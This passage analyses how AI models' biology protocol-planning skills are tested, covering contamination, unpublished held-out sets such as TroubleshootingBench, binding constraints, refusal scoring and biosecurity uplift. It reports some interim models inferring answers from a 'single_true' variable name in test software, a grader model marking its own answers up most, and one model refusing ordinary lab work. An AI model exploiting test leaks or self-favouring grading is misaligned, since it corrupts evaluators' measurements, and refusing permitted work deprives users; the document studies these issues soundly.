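The scores also depend on the grader. When Claude Opus 5 regraded 20 of the tasks, it gave every model higher marks than GPT-5.6 Terra had, by an average of 5.7 points. It raised the marks for its own answers by 10.6 points, more than for any other model's. This could be favouritism, or its answers may have contained more borderline points for a lenient grader to accept. Both graders put Claude Opus 5 first, so the top ranking is fairly reliable, but the figure of 59.2% is much less so.

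### Protocol extension in Anthropic's system cards

Benchling also made a test of this kind that Anthropic uses. A system card is a document in which a developer reports the tests it ran on a new model. In the card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, Anthropic describes a test of whether a model can take an online protocol and "extend it in additional directions". Anthropic reported the test again in September, in a card that covers Claude Mythos 5.1:

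| | July card | September card |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.4% | 80.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | not tested | 77.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not reported | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.3% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not reported | 52.8% |

Between the two cards, Anthropic removed external network access from this test. If the models had been finding the answers online, their scores should have fallen, but none did. However, the September card still lists web search among the tools for its protocol tests, so it is unclear how much of the web the models could still reach. This weakens the evidence against search-time contamination. The change also did not affect what the models had learned in training.

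Both cards also report a separate test of finding and fixing errors in protocols, on which the models rank quite differently. In September, Claude Opus 5 scored 61.1% on it, behind Claude Sonnet 5 at 62.3% and Claude Mythos 5.1 at 70.2%. Claude Opus 5 was almost 20 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at extending protocols, so the two tests seem to require different abilities. A developer that reported only the error-finding scores would have missed most of the difference between these models.

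Anthropic's scores are much higher than those on BenchBench-Protocol, where Claude Opus 5 got 59.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 47.1%. The BenchBench-Protocol team selected tasks for their difficulty, which may explain the gap. Anthropic describes its test in a single sentence and doesn't give the number of tasks or the scoring rules. An extension also doesn't have to involve a binding constraint. For example, a model could extend the PCR protocol with a clean-up before sequencing by recalling a second published protocol and attaching it to the end.

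### Designs that software can check

When software can check a design, the rubric problem largely disappears, because the test can accept any answer that works. The tester can also generate new cases easily. In the PCR task above, a short program could vary the number of tubes, the amount of master mix and the volume to keep, then accept any reaction volume within the limits.

For SeqQA2, the part of LABBench2 about DNA and protein sequences, a biologist at the company behind the benchmark wrote 20 question templates. Laurent and colleagues expanded each template into 20 questions with different sequences or data. One template asks for a pair of PCR primers. Many pairs would be correct, so a program simulates the PCR with the model's primers and checks the outcome.

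Recall helps little when the sequence is new. A 20-base primer has 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences, and the right ones depend on the DNA in the question. However, some SeqQA2 questions use real genes, and scientists may have published primers for them. A model could also practise on the question templates, which stay the same while the sequences change.

SeqQA2 tests single steps rather than whole plans. The models did worst when they had to find or change a short piece within a longer sequence, as in primer design. Their scores rose substantially when they had tools, probably because they could run code. Many of the failures without tools may therefore have come from difficulty handling long strings of letters rather than ignorance of biology.

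CloningQA is a better test of planning because the model has to plan the whole process of joining pieces of DNA. But it has only 14 tasks, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 26 percentage points either way.

### BenchBench-Cloning

*BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 50 planning tasks taken from scientists' laboratory notebooks on Benchling. The model receives a request for a plasmid and a list of up to eight starting plasmids, with notes on their properties. It has no web access, but it can run code and consult the instructions for 42 simulated laboratory operations. A simulator carries out the model's plan, which passes if it ends with a single product whose sequence matches the hidden target, whatever route the model took.

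Sivakumar and colleagues classified the tasks by the main constraint each one imposes, and several of these constraints are binding. In 11 tasks, the constraint is methylation. Many strains of *E. coli* attach small chemical marks to their DNA, and some of the enzymes used to cut plasmids can't cut at a marked site. The usual instruction to cut the plasmid with a certain enzyme, though otherwise correct, then fails. The model's plan has to account for the strain the plasmid was grown in, and either regrow it in a strain that doesn't add the marks or avoid the blocked site. In 4 other tasks, part of the DNA is so rich in the bases G and C that PCR can't copy through it, so the plan has to include another way to obtain that piece.

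The models passed these shares of their attempts:

| | Planning tasks passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 15.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 6.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.0% |

These scores are low, but the successes are strong evidence of planning. The starting materials and the target come from a particular scientist's notebook, so the model is unlikely to have been trained on a complete plan that fits them. In ten attempts at each of the 50 tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 36 at least once.

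The failures are harder to interpret. Gemini 4 Argon refused 104 of its 500 attempts, although this is ordinary laboratory work, and it passed about 19% of the rest. For GPT-6 Astra, two thirds of the failed attempts stopped at a primer problem, such as two primers that would stick to each other. Only 5 of its 365 failures produced the wrong sequence. Its plans usually aimed for the right product but used materials or steps that didn't work together. The simulator also enforces its own rules about primers, and a real reaction might sometimes succeed where the simulator stops. Testing a version of each task without the awkward constraint would show how many of the failures came from the constraint and how many from primer design in general.

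In 15 further tasks, based mostly on published studies, the model has to decide which pieces of DNA an experiment needs. GPT-6 Astra passed 42.7% of its attempts at these, which brought its overall score to 30.6%. The other models' overall scores ranged from 8.6% to 22.2%. One experiment called for five constructs, including a control to rule out a second explanation of the result. Of the eight models' 39 answers, 38 got the other four constructs right, but none included the control. This is a failure of planning in a narrow sense, because the request didn't ask for the control, and the models had to infer the need for it from the experiment's purpose.

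Sivakumar and colleagues have put these 15 tasks and their reference solutions online, so later scores on this part of the test will be harder to trust.

### Common adaptations are published too

Biologists often run out of reagents, borrow unsuitable machines and inherit badly labelled plasmids, and manuals and forums are full of their advice on how to cope. A sceptic could therefore object that a binding constraint doesn't prevent contamination, because the model can recall a published adaptation instead of the original protocol.

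This objection is often right for single constraints, such as the one-hour PCR. It also holds for methylation, since suppliers of restriction enzymes explain which ones it blocks. A model that solves a methylation task almost certainly learned about the problem from published text, as biologists do. But it also has to identify that the rule applies to the plasmid in the task and find a route that works with the other materials.

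Combining constraints makes it much less likely that someone has published the whole solution. If there are 30 common constraints, they form 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three. But a combination is only a better test if the constraints affect one another, as the one-hour limit and the 3,000-base-pair target do. In the master mix task, the shortage requires a smaller reaction volume, but the volume must still be large enough to keep some product, and the small volume that results creates a new problem with the pipette.

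Testers can also measure how much published adaptations help. They could write some constraints that have a published solution and others, equally hard for biologists, for which a thorough search finds none. A model that does much better on the first group is probably recalling many of the published solutions. If it does about equally well on both, the objection hardly applies to that model.

A test can also ask for a better protocol than the published one, so that reciting the original isn't enough. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* explains why Gibson assembly suits this purpose. Biologists have used this method of joining DNA since 2009, it takes place in one tube at one temperature, and it has a clear measure of success. A laboratory can therefore test whether a model's version works better. It would still need to search the literature to check whether someone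 had already published the improvement.

A constraint also loses its value once the task and its solution are online. Changing the numbers is easy and stops a model from succeeding by recalling "8 µL", but a model that has learned from the published solution to calculate the two limits and prepare a common mixture can still solve the task. To test that model's planning, the tester would need conditions that conflict in a different way.

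## Protocols that were never published

Altered protocols and new constraints both start from text that a model may have read. A tester can avoid this by starting from a protocol that has never been online, such as instructions in a biologist's notebook. A model can't have memorised that text in training or find it in a search. If the tester also keeps the questions private, they form a held-out set, meaning test material that stays out of training data.

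### How OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced TroubleshootingBench after outside reviewers recommended changes to its biology tests. OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering to write out protocols they had used themselves and that were not online. Each protocol had to give the exact steps, equipment and reagents. A scientist who had adapted a protocol from a publication had to change several steps significantly.

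The scientists then wrote three questions for each protocol. Each question describes a step done wrongly and the bad result, and the model has to explain briefly what went wrong. Many of the errors concern handling, such as how a person breaks up a tissue sample. A question in this style could describe a plasmid preparation in which one solution bursts the bacteria and a later one makes most of their contents clump together. The experimenter shakes the tube hard after adding the first solution, and the finished plasmid contains a lot of DNA from the bacterial chromosome. The right answer is that shaking broke the chromosome into pieces small enough to stay in the liquid with the plasmid, and that the experimenter should have turned the tube over gently.

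The scientists submitted more than 100 protocols. OpenAI kept 52 after other experts reviewed them, and these yielded 156 questions. To set a baseline, Wallace and colleagues had 12 other PhD experts answer one question from each protocol, and gave the models the same 52 questions. The experts' 80th-percentile score was 36.4%, meaning that about four in five of them scored no higher than that. The experts presumably had to answer questions outside their own specialities, which may be why they scored so low.

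Every model scored lower still, and OpenAI's o3 scored highest. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss did significantly better than DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, but those three had no browsing tool. Even when a protocol is unpublished, a search can find useful advice on similar ones.

### Scores up to GPT-6

OpenAI kept using the test, including in its December 2025 card for GPT-5.2. By September 2026 its models were scoring higher than the experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives scores of 48.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 45.3% for GPT-6 Sol and 38.6% for GPT-6 Luna.

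An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol from July 2026, had probably passed the threshold already. It scored higher than GPT-6 Luna on every test in this group, so it must have scored above 38.6%. The comparison may have used a later version of GPT-5.6 Sol than the one first released, but OpenAI expects such differences to be slight.

GPT-6 Astra's 12-point lead over the experts is less secure than it looks because both scores are uncertain. The model's margin of error is about 14 points if it answered the same 52 questions as the experts, and about 8 points if it answered all 156.

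How refusals are scored matters even more. OpenAI counted them as wrong answers in the 48.4% score. It also gives an adjusted score of 63.5%, an upper bound that counts them as correct. The difference implies that the model refused about 15% of the questions and got about 57% (48.4 / 85) of the rest right.

OpenAI believes that the test may be approaching saturation, the point at which better models stop getting noticeably better scores, and is considering retiring it. A score of 48% could be near the ceiling, which may be well below 100% because a short-answer question can have several defensible answers and the grader accepts only one. At the end of October, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life sciences model, still listed TroubleshootingBench among its evaluations.

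The set appears to have stayed private. In September 2026, OpenAI still described the protocols as non-public and the test as uncontaminated.

### The tacit-knowledge questions

OpenAI has a second unpublished set of 60 four-option multiple-choice questions, which deal directly with hazardous work. It wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a firm experienced with dangerous biological agents. The questions test tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing a job or asking colleagues and seldom write down. To answer some of them, an outsider would have to track down the people who wrote a paper. Only people who have tried the procedure should know the answers to others.

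The expert baseline on this set depends heavily on the statistic used. When OpenAI took the experts' most common answer to each question, that consensus was right 80% of the time, while the 80th-percentile score among individual experts was 63%. A consensus does better because people who don't know the answer tend to choose different wrong options. In August 2025, every model OpenAI tested scored above 63% and none scored above 80%, so the same results could support a claim that models had overtaken experts or that they had not. Wallace and colleagues also tried taking the most common of many answers from gpt-oss, but its score didn't improve, presumably because the model kept making the same mistakes.

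GPT-6 Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly (63.3%) and refused 16. Counting the refusals as correct would raise its score to 90%. Random guesses on those 16 would have added about 4 correct answers, for a score of 70%. To match the experts' consensus, the model would have needed to get 10 of the 16 right. It could well have done so, since it got 38 of the other 44 right, but the questions it refused may have been harder.

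OpenAI calls this set uncontaminated because it has never been published. That is a good reason to rule out leakage of the test items themselves, but some of the answers could still be in the training data, since a scientist may have mentioned the crucial detail in a thesis or on a forum. The high scores make this possibility worth considering, because the writers chose facts they thought nobody could look up.

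### Twenty decisions from laboratory records

Gamow Labs, a company that produces biological data for AI developers, has built a test from laboratories' private records. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), not to be confused with the older LAB-Bench, describes the test's 20 tasks in drug discovery and genomics. The model receives the records that existed when a laboratory had to make a decision, but not the decision or the laboratory's interpretation. It has to commit to a next step, and a grader checks its answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

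Five AI agents attempted each task once:

| | Criteria passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.8% | 34–48% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.5% | 33–49% |
| Grok 4.7 | 29.6% | 23–37% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 28.2% | 23–34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.4% | 13–24% |

With 20 tasks, the test can separate the top two agents from the bottom one but not from each other. The 406 criteria add less precision than 406 independent criteria would, because an agent that misunderstands a task will fail many of that task's criteria together.

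The agents passed 47% of the criteria for identifying what something was, and 21% of those for choosing, committing or ranking. None passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. Such choices are the core of planning, so LabBench tests planning more directly than a question about a planted error does.

In one task, the agents had to choose how to use the enzyme Tn5 to cut DNA into fragments for sequencing. With 5 µL of enzyme for 2 minutes, most fragments were about 210 base pairs long. With 2.5 µL for 5 minutes, the peak size was slightly higher, at 238 base pairs, but a good deal of the DNA remained in much longer pieces. The laboratory chose the first condition, but all five agents chose the second.

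Reilly and colleagues then added a sentence to this task advising the agent to judge the whole range of fragment sizes, and GPT-6 Astra made the same choice as the laboratory. They added similar advice for four other decisions that every agent had got wrong. GPT-6 Astra got all five right, and its average score on these tasks rose from about 33% to 64%. They conclude that the model has the knowledge but doesn't reliably use it.

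That is plausible, but the hints were strong. In another task, four of the five agents had already designed the right experiment and ranked it second. The hint was to rank first the experiment that could "tell a cause from a bystander", which nearly gives the answer. Reilly and colleagues also ran each hinted task only once, and a model sometimes changes its answer on a second attempt even without a hint. To find out how much the useful hints added, they would need to repeat the tasks without hints and with equally long hints about irrelevant evidence.

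The 40.8% doesn't measure how far models trail scientists. Gamow Labs reworked any task that a model solved too easily, which lowers the scores. The criteria come from one laboratory's decision, and other competent biologists might have decided differently. The company also offers to make more such tasks for developers, so it benefits commercially if models do badly on them.

### Separating novelty from difficulty

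A model may do worse on unpublished protocols simply because they are harder. As with altered protocols, testers can use experts' scores to allow for this. Suppose that a model scores 60% on published protocols and 35% on unpublished ones, while experts score 50% and 36%. Then:

excess drop = (model's published − unpublished score) − (experts' published − unpublished score)

= (60 − 35) − (50 − 36) = 25 − 14 = 11 points

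Difficulty alone should have lowered the model's score to about 46%, and the other 11 points of the drop may be due to its exposure to the published protocols.

The size of the excess drop depends somewhat on whether it is calculated from points or proportions. The experts kept 72% of their original score (36/50). If the model had kept 72% of its own, it would have scored 43%, and the excess drop would be only 8 points. Testers should choose published questions on which the model and the experts score similarly, because the two methods then agree better.

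Chance is a bigger problem, because with 52 questions in each set and four independent scores, the margin of error for the excess drop is about 26 points. Reducing it to 11 would take about 300 questions in each set. Averaging the scores of many experts would help, but 52 questions per set would still be too few to detect an effect of this size reliably.

Experts also remember published protocols. A biologist who has used a popular plasmid kit for years will do better on questions about its published protocol than on questions about a stranger's private version. Part of the experts' 14-point drop would then occur because they are less familiar with the private versions, and the calculation would underestimate the effect on the model. Testers can reduce this error by asking each expert whether they have used the procedure and separately analysing the answers from those who have.

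The tester can match the two sets by pairing each unpublished protocol with a published one of similar length for the same procedure, and having the same people write the same kinds of questions about both. The same experts should then answer all the questions in shuffled order, with equal time and web access for both sets.

A tester with enough unpublished protocols would not need experts. They could post a random half of the protocols online, keep all the questions private, and wait for models with newer training data. Because the halves are chosen at random, they should be equally hard on average, so a clear gap in scores between them would be due to exposure. Wei and colleagues similarly inserted random texts into their training data. The test would take a year or more, though, and a protocol posted in one place might affect a model too little to detect.

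### Why OpenAI's baselines don't allow the calculation

OpenAI reports experts' and models' scores on both published and unpublished protocols, so it is tempting to put them into the formula:

| | ProtocolQA, open answers (published protocols) | TroubleshootingBench (unpublished protocols) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert threshold | 54% | 36.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | 48.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 44.4% | 45.3% |
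| GPT-6 Luna | 34.9% | 38.6% |

For GPT-6 Astra, the excess drop would be (41.4 − 48.4) − (54 − 36.4), or about −25 points. Taken literally, this would mean the model handles unpublished protocols far better than experts do.

But OpenAI tested different people on the two benchmarks, 19 scientists on ProtocolQA and 12 on TroubleshootingBench, and the second group may have been weaker or further from their own fields. The 80th percentile of 12 scores, as usually calculated, lies between the third- and fourth-highest, so one unusually good or bad recruit could move it by several points.

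The two thresholds may also not be the same statistic. OpenAI's card for gpt-oss calls the 54% a consensus score, while Wallace and colleagues and the GPT-6 card call it the 80th percentile. On the tacit-knowledge questions, the consensus was 17 points above the 80th percentile. That is about the difference between 54% and 36.4%, so if the older description is right and the 54% is a consensus score, the experts may not have found the unpublished protocols harder. Medians would be easier to compare, but OpenAI gives a median for ProtocolQA (42%) and not for TroubleshootingBench.

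The questions also differ. ProtocolQA contains egregious errors in well-known protocols, while TroubleshootingBench contains subtler errors that often depend on handling. Even if the same panel answered both, its scores would not show how much of the drop on TroubleshootingBench came from the protocols being unpublished.

All three GPT-6 models did slightly better on the unpublished protocols than on the published ones. If their ProtocolQA scores came mostly from remembering the source protocols, we would expect them to do worse on the unpublished ones. This is only modest evidence against a large effect of exposure on ProtocolQA, because the unpublished questions could happen to be easier for models, even if they aren't easier for people. OpenAI could find out more at little cost by giving a new panel of experts a mix of questions from both sets and publishing every expert's score.

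### Unpublished protocols resemble published ones

Someone who writes an unpublished protocol for a plasmid preparation probably learned the procedure from a kit manual and changed what didn't work. If a question concerns a step they didn't change, the model can answer it from the manual as easily as it could answer a question about a published protocol.

OpenAI's rule about significant changes helps only if the questions concern the changed steps. But if a scientist changed steps just to satisfy the rule, nobody may have run the protocol in its final form, and it could contain an accidental error besides the intended one. The reviewers would have to catch that error by reading the protocol.

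A tester can check for resemblance by finding the public protocol closest to each private one and giving it, along with the question, to a second group of experts or models. If the public protocol makes the question much easier, the question depends on published text and belongs in a separate category. The tester can also sort all the questions by how similar their protocols are to public ones. If a model does well on the most similar and badly on the least similar, while experts do equally well on both, the model is probably drawing on the public versions.

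OpenAI takes a related precaution in a newer test, in which models predict how mutations affect the human protein SHP2. The test's measurements are unpublished, but scientists have already published results for some of the mutants, so OpenAI kept the well-studied ones out of the scored part. A writer of protocol questions could likewise leave out any step that the private protocol shares with a popular manual.

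### Hands-on knowledge and novelty

TroubleshootingBench combines two things that a tester would like to measure separately: whether the model can handle a protocol it hasn't read, and whether it knows how laboratory work feels in practice. Four questions about plasmid preparations show how to pull them apart:

| | Error in a written value | Error in handling |
|---|---|---|
| Published protocol | Too little of the solution that bursts the cells | Shaking the tube instead of turning it gently |
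| Unpublished protocol | Too little of that laboratory's own version of the solution | Shaking the tube in that laboratory's procedure |

ProtocolQA consists mainly of questions of the kind at the top left of the table, and TroubleshootingBench mainly of the kind at the bottom right. Someone who compares only these two tests can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the kind of error or from whether the protocol was published. With questions of all four kinds, the tester could compare published and unpublished protocols for each kind of error.

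Hands-on knowledge affects how useful a model would be in a laboratory, so there's no reason to remove these questions, but they measure planning poorly. A model can choose sensible steps in a sensible order without knowing that one of them must be done gently. It may also know not to shake the tube, because many manuals include that advice, and still be unable to plan anything. To test planning with unpublished material, the tester could give the model the private protocol and add a binding constraint, such as a shortage of one solution.

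### Small sets that outsiders can't check

Private sets are small because specialists have to write every item. Asking several questions about each protocol makes a set look larger than it is, because a model that misunderstands a protocol may get every question about it wrong. If the correlation between answers about the same protocol is 0.3, an invented but reasonable figure, the 156 questions in TroubleshootingBench provide about as much information as 98 independent ones (156 / (1 + 2 × 0.3)). A tester with a fixed budget will usually learn more from new protocols than from extra questions about old ones.

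An outsider also has to trust the developer that the questions are sound, the grading is fair and the set is as private as the developer believes. An independent organisation can help by holding the questions and running the test itself. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, does this with 322 questions on troubleshooting in virology. OpenAI ran them on GPT-6 Astra and reported 55.8%, or about 60% without the refused questions. SecureBio tested a pre-release version and got 57.8%, also without refusals. The two results are close enough to suggest that OpenAI ran and graded this test fairly, though they don't show that the questions are good.

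A developer that keeps a question set private could publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code calculated from the file. The hash doesn't reveal the questions, but it would change if anybody edited them. After retiring the set, the developer could release the questions so that outsiders could check them against the hash and look for mistakes. If OpenAI retires TroubleshootingBench, it could release at least the questions about routine work. The tacit-knowledge questions are too sensitive to release, so trusted specialists would have to review them in confidence.

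### How private sets leak

Each use of a private question set risks leaking it. A model with a search tool may paste a question into a search engine. A tester who sends the questions to another company's model leaves copies on that company's servers, and those copies could end up in training data unless a contract forbids it. The experts who answered the questions may remember them or keep notes. Testers can limit these risks by switching off web access, running open models on their own machines and keeping a list of everyone who has seen the file. They can also add a canary string to make some later leaks detectable.

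A private test set can lose its value even if nobody leaks it. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model on the same private set and releases the one with the highest score. If the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the chosen version's score will on average be about 4.6 points above its true level. By selecting on the score, the developer has in effect trained slightly on the test. The developer can avoid this bias by using one private set to choose between versions and saving another for a single final measurement.

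Test software sometimes reveals information about the answers. In a private OpenAI test, a model received five candidate proteins and had to pick out those that bind to a target. Exactly one did, but this wasn't in the prompt. Some interim versions of the model inferred it from a variable name in the test software containing "single_true". If credit requires naming exactly the right proteins, knowing that only one binds raises the chance of a correct guess from 1 in 31 to 1 in 5. The final version of GPT-6 Astra scored 0%, so the clue can't have inflated its score. OpenAI found the problem by reading transcripts of the model's work and is retiring the test partly because of it.

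Some private material will stay private only for a while. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, a test that asks models to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. It uses 21 results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026 and haven't yet shared publicly. Academics usually want to publish, and once they do, the results can enter training data. Testers who use such material should record the expected publication dates and drop each item when its date arrives.

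Regularly replacing test material is the most dependable protection. OpenAI has done this in software security, where it suspected that models were recalling old, published flaws. It built a new version of one test from flaws that came to light after GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff. The model scored 100% on the old version and 31.5% on the new one, but these figures aren't directly comparable because the old version also gave credit for partial success.

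New laboratory protocols have to come from busy scientists, whereas new software flaws appear every week. OpenAI kept only about half of the protocols it received for TroubleshootingBench, so a replacement of the same size would need roughly another hundred submissions. It would also need new expert scores, since the 36.4% applies only to the old questions. Keeping some of the old questions in the new set for one round would let testers estimate whether a change in scores came from the models or from the questions.

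## What recall and planning each say about danger

People who use scores to judge danger may wonder whether they need unpublished test sets, which are expensive to build and hard to keep private.

### The case for ignoring contamination

Someone who wants to cause harm needs instructions that work, and a model that has memorised a working procedure can supply them. On this argument, a high score on published protocols is a warning whether it reflects recall or planning. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) lend this some support in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, where they argue that the simplest route to misusing biology requires only basic laboratory skills and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience. If so, written instructions would take an attacker further than many people assume, even if the model only recited them.

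The usual reply is that a model could memorise the procedure only because it was available to read, so the attacker could probably have found it too. OpenAI's own threshold includes this comparison. As Wallace and colleagues explain, a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift" towards creating a known threat, which means help beyond what they would have had anyway:

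uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success without it

Suppose that 60% of beginners can prepare a plasmid with only a search engine, and 63% can do it with a model that recites the kit manual. The model's recall is perfect, but its uplift is only 3 percentage points. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that models with search tools offer limited uplift where people could use the same tools themselves.

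This reply makes the right comparison, but searching can be harder than it implies. A beginner has to know what to look for, choose between versions and understand the terms. In a study by Scale Labs and its partners, novices with a model consistently outperformed those limited to internet search on complex written biology tasks. The study doesn't show how much of the help came from recall. Recall can also be worse than search because a model may garble the text, as GPT-4 did with the salt in the ethanol precipitation, while a search returns the original.

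### Complete, incomplete and unpublished procedures

How much recall adds depends on what is already public:

| The procedure is | What recall adds to a search | What planning adds |
|---|---|---|
| Public and complete | Some time saved | Changes to suit the user's equipment, and reasons for a failure |
| Public, but scattered or missing details | Details gathered from many places | Details that nobody published |
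| Not public | Almost nothing | Possibly the procedure itself |

The PCR protocol is public and complete, so a model that recites it saves the user a few minutes. A model that can plan is more useful when the master mix runs short or the gel shows no band, although common problems have published solutions too.

Recall may add most when the information is scattered. Suppose a biologist wants to grow a harmless soil bacterium. The growth medium is in an article, the temperature is in a thesis, and a warning against shaking the flask is in a forum post. A model trained on all three could give the whole method, while someone searching might never find the forum post. But if nobody wrote down how long to grow the culture, a model that depends on recall will probably give the usual time for other bacteria. A model that can plan might instead suggest measuring the density every hour and stopping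 when growth slows.

Tests built from complete protocols measure neither of these abilities well. In *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a more suitable kind of test it built for software, in which coding agents must recreate biological AI tools from limited public information. A tester could do something similar with a routine protocol by withholding a detail that appears in no other public text.

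A score earned by recall is almost no evidence of whether a model could produce a procedure that isn't public. The model might recall a related public procedure, but it would still have to work out the differences. An assessor worried about unpublished procedures therefore needs evidence of planning, such as success with binding constraints.

A single project can include steps of all three kinds. A model that recalls eight of ten steps and can't plan the other two may leave its user stuck, even though it would do well on a test that scores each step separately.

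### Filtered training data and stand-in protocols

Filtering the training data makes it harder to judge a model's hazardous abilities from its performance on harmless stand-in protocols. OpenAI removed text about hazardous biology before training gpt-oss, using filters it had already used for GPT-4o. Such filters are unlikely to remove PCR protocols or plasmid preparations, so the remaining training data may include most of the stand-in protocols but few of the hazardous ones.

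Suppose that a model always answers correctly when it remembers the source protocol, and otherwise has a chance *q* of working out the answer. If it remembers a share *r* of the sources, its score is *r* + (1 − *r*)*q*. Two invented models can then get the same score on harmless protocols and very different scores on hazardous ones:

| | Sources remembered (*r*) | Worked out otherwise (*q*) | Harmless protocols | Hazardous protocols, all filtered out |
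|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly recalls | 70% | 40% | 82% | 40% |
| Only plans | 0% | 82% | 82% | 82% |

The model that mostly recalls scores about twice as high on the stand-ins as on hazardous protocols. The table assumes that planning skill carries over completely, which is optimistic for procedures that need specialised handling. More would carry over if Jia and colleagues are right that the simplest route needs only basic skills.

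O'Brien and colleagues showed that filtering can produce this kind of gap in knowledge. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text, then tested them with harmless questions related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training text. The filtered models did no better than guessing in the harder of two question formats, and they showed no apparent loss of unrelated knowledge. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject.

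This is less certain for the largest models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which filtering reduced performance more in larger models, but the largest model tested had only 1.8 billion parameters.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using text it finds later. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models did well. A search tool could therefore close much of the gap in the table, if the hazardous text is online and the model is willing to use it.

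The results for gpt-oss do not show the gap expected from the table. After Wallace and colleagues retrained the model and stopped it from refusing, it beat the expert baseline on written questions about biological threats but stayed below it on ProtocolQA. Either the filters let enough hazardous text through, or browsing and extra training made up for what they removed. The two scores are hard to compare because the written questions mainly test knowledge, while ProtocolQA mainly tests troubleshooting. Even so, an assessor who saw only the ProtocolQA score could have underestimated the model's hazardous knowledge. It isn't safe to adjust a stand-in score on the assumption that a filter worked.

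### The dispute over ProtocolQA

OpenAI planned to let anyone download gpt-oss, so it had to consider what people might do by retraining it. Before the release in August 2025, it asked three outside parties to review its tests of this risk: METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models), SecureBio, and the researcher Daniel Kang. They read details of the training data and an early draft of the paper by Wallace and colleagues, then questioned the team for an hour.

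The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 they had marked most urgent. One reviewer, not named in OpenAI's model card, recommended omitting ProtocolQA from the thresholds for dangerous capability. The stated reason was that the test covers real-world troubleshooting risk imperfectly, and contamination wasn't mentioned. OpenAI refused because the test provided a "unique safety signal" and removing it would leave a major gap. It added that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.

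According to METR (2025), ProtocolQA mattered so much because it was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3, an earlier model close to the High threshold, had not beaten the experts. METR had asked OpenAI to justify including it, and OpenAI answered that, of the four tests, only ProtocolQA could measure the ability to detect errors.

The recommendation to drop ProtocolQA is about the test's coverage rather than contamination. A model could miss the errors in ProtocolQA and still help with problems that the test leaves out. Contamination is a less serious objection here, because it normally raises a score and OpenAI was relying on a low one. The retrained gpt-oss fell short of the experts even though its training text probably included many of the source protocols and it had practised on similar errors. It would presumably have scored even lower on an uncontaminated version,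 so contamination made ProtocolQA a conservative test for showing that the model was below expert level.

The reviewers also asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA. METR reported that an earlier version had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models. According to OpenAI's card, it reran o3 with a list of blocked websites for consistency, so answers found online may have been part of the problem. OpenAI also confirmed that the model never refused ProtocolQA's questions. It then added TroubleshootingBench, a similar test that avoids contamination by using unpublished protocols. Both o3 and gpt-oss scored below the experts on that test too, so that finding no longer depended on published protocols.

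METR was less satisfied with the thresholds. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them or its reasons for choosing them. METR had worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication. Outsiders therefore can't tell what a higher ProtocolQA score would have changed.

OpenAI has kept both tests, and its system card for GPT-5.2-Codex lists them side by side. Their results now conflict for GPT-6 Astra, which would look less capable if OpenAI reported only ProtocolQA.

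OpenAI abandoned a popular coding benchmark because of contamination and recommended a replacement in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Treating that benchmark differently from ProtocolQA is defensible. Developers used high scores on the coding benchmark to show progress, and contamination can produce high scores without progress. Contamination is much less likely to explain a low score on ProtocolQA.

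### False alarms and false reassurance

A contaminated test can lead a developer to restrict a model that can only recite routine protocols. Biologists then lose a useful assistant, and the developer spends effort on safeguards when it may need that effort elsewhere. Contamination can also hide danger. In the formula above, a model that remembers 70% of the sources scores 82% if it can work out 40% of the remaining answers, and 94% if it can work out 80%. Doubling its ability to plan raises its score by only 12 points, compared with 40 points on unpublished protocols.

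A developer eager to release a model might also dismiss a high score as memorisation without checking. A model that has memorised some protocols may still be able to plan.

When to restrict a model depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If missing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as restricting a safe one, restriction is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. With a threshold that low, a high score may justify temporary restrictions even if recall could explain it. But if nearly every model gets a high score by recall, the score hardly changes the estimated chance of danger, and the developer needs a better test.

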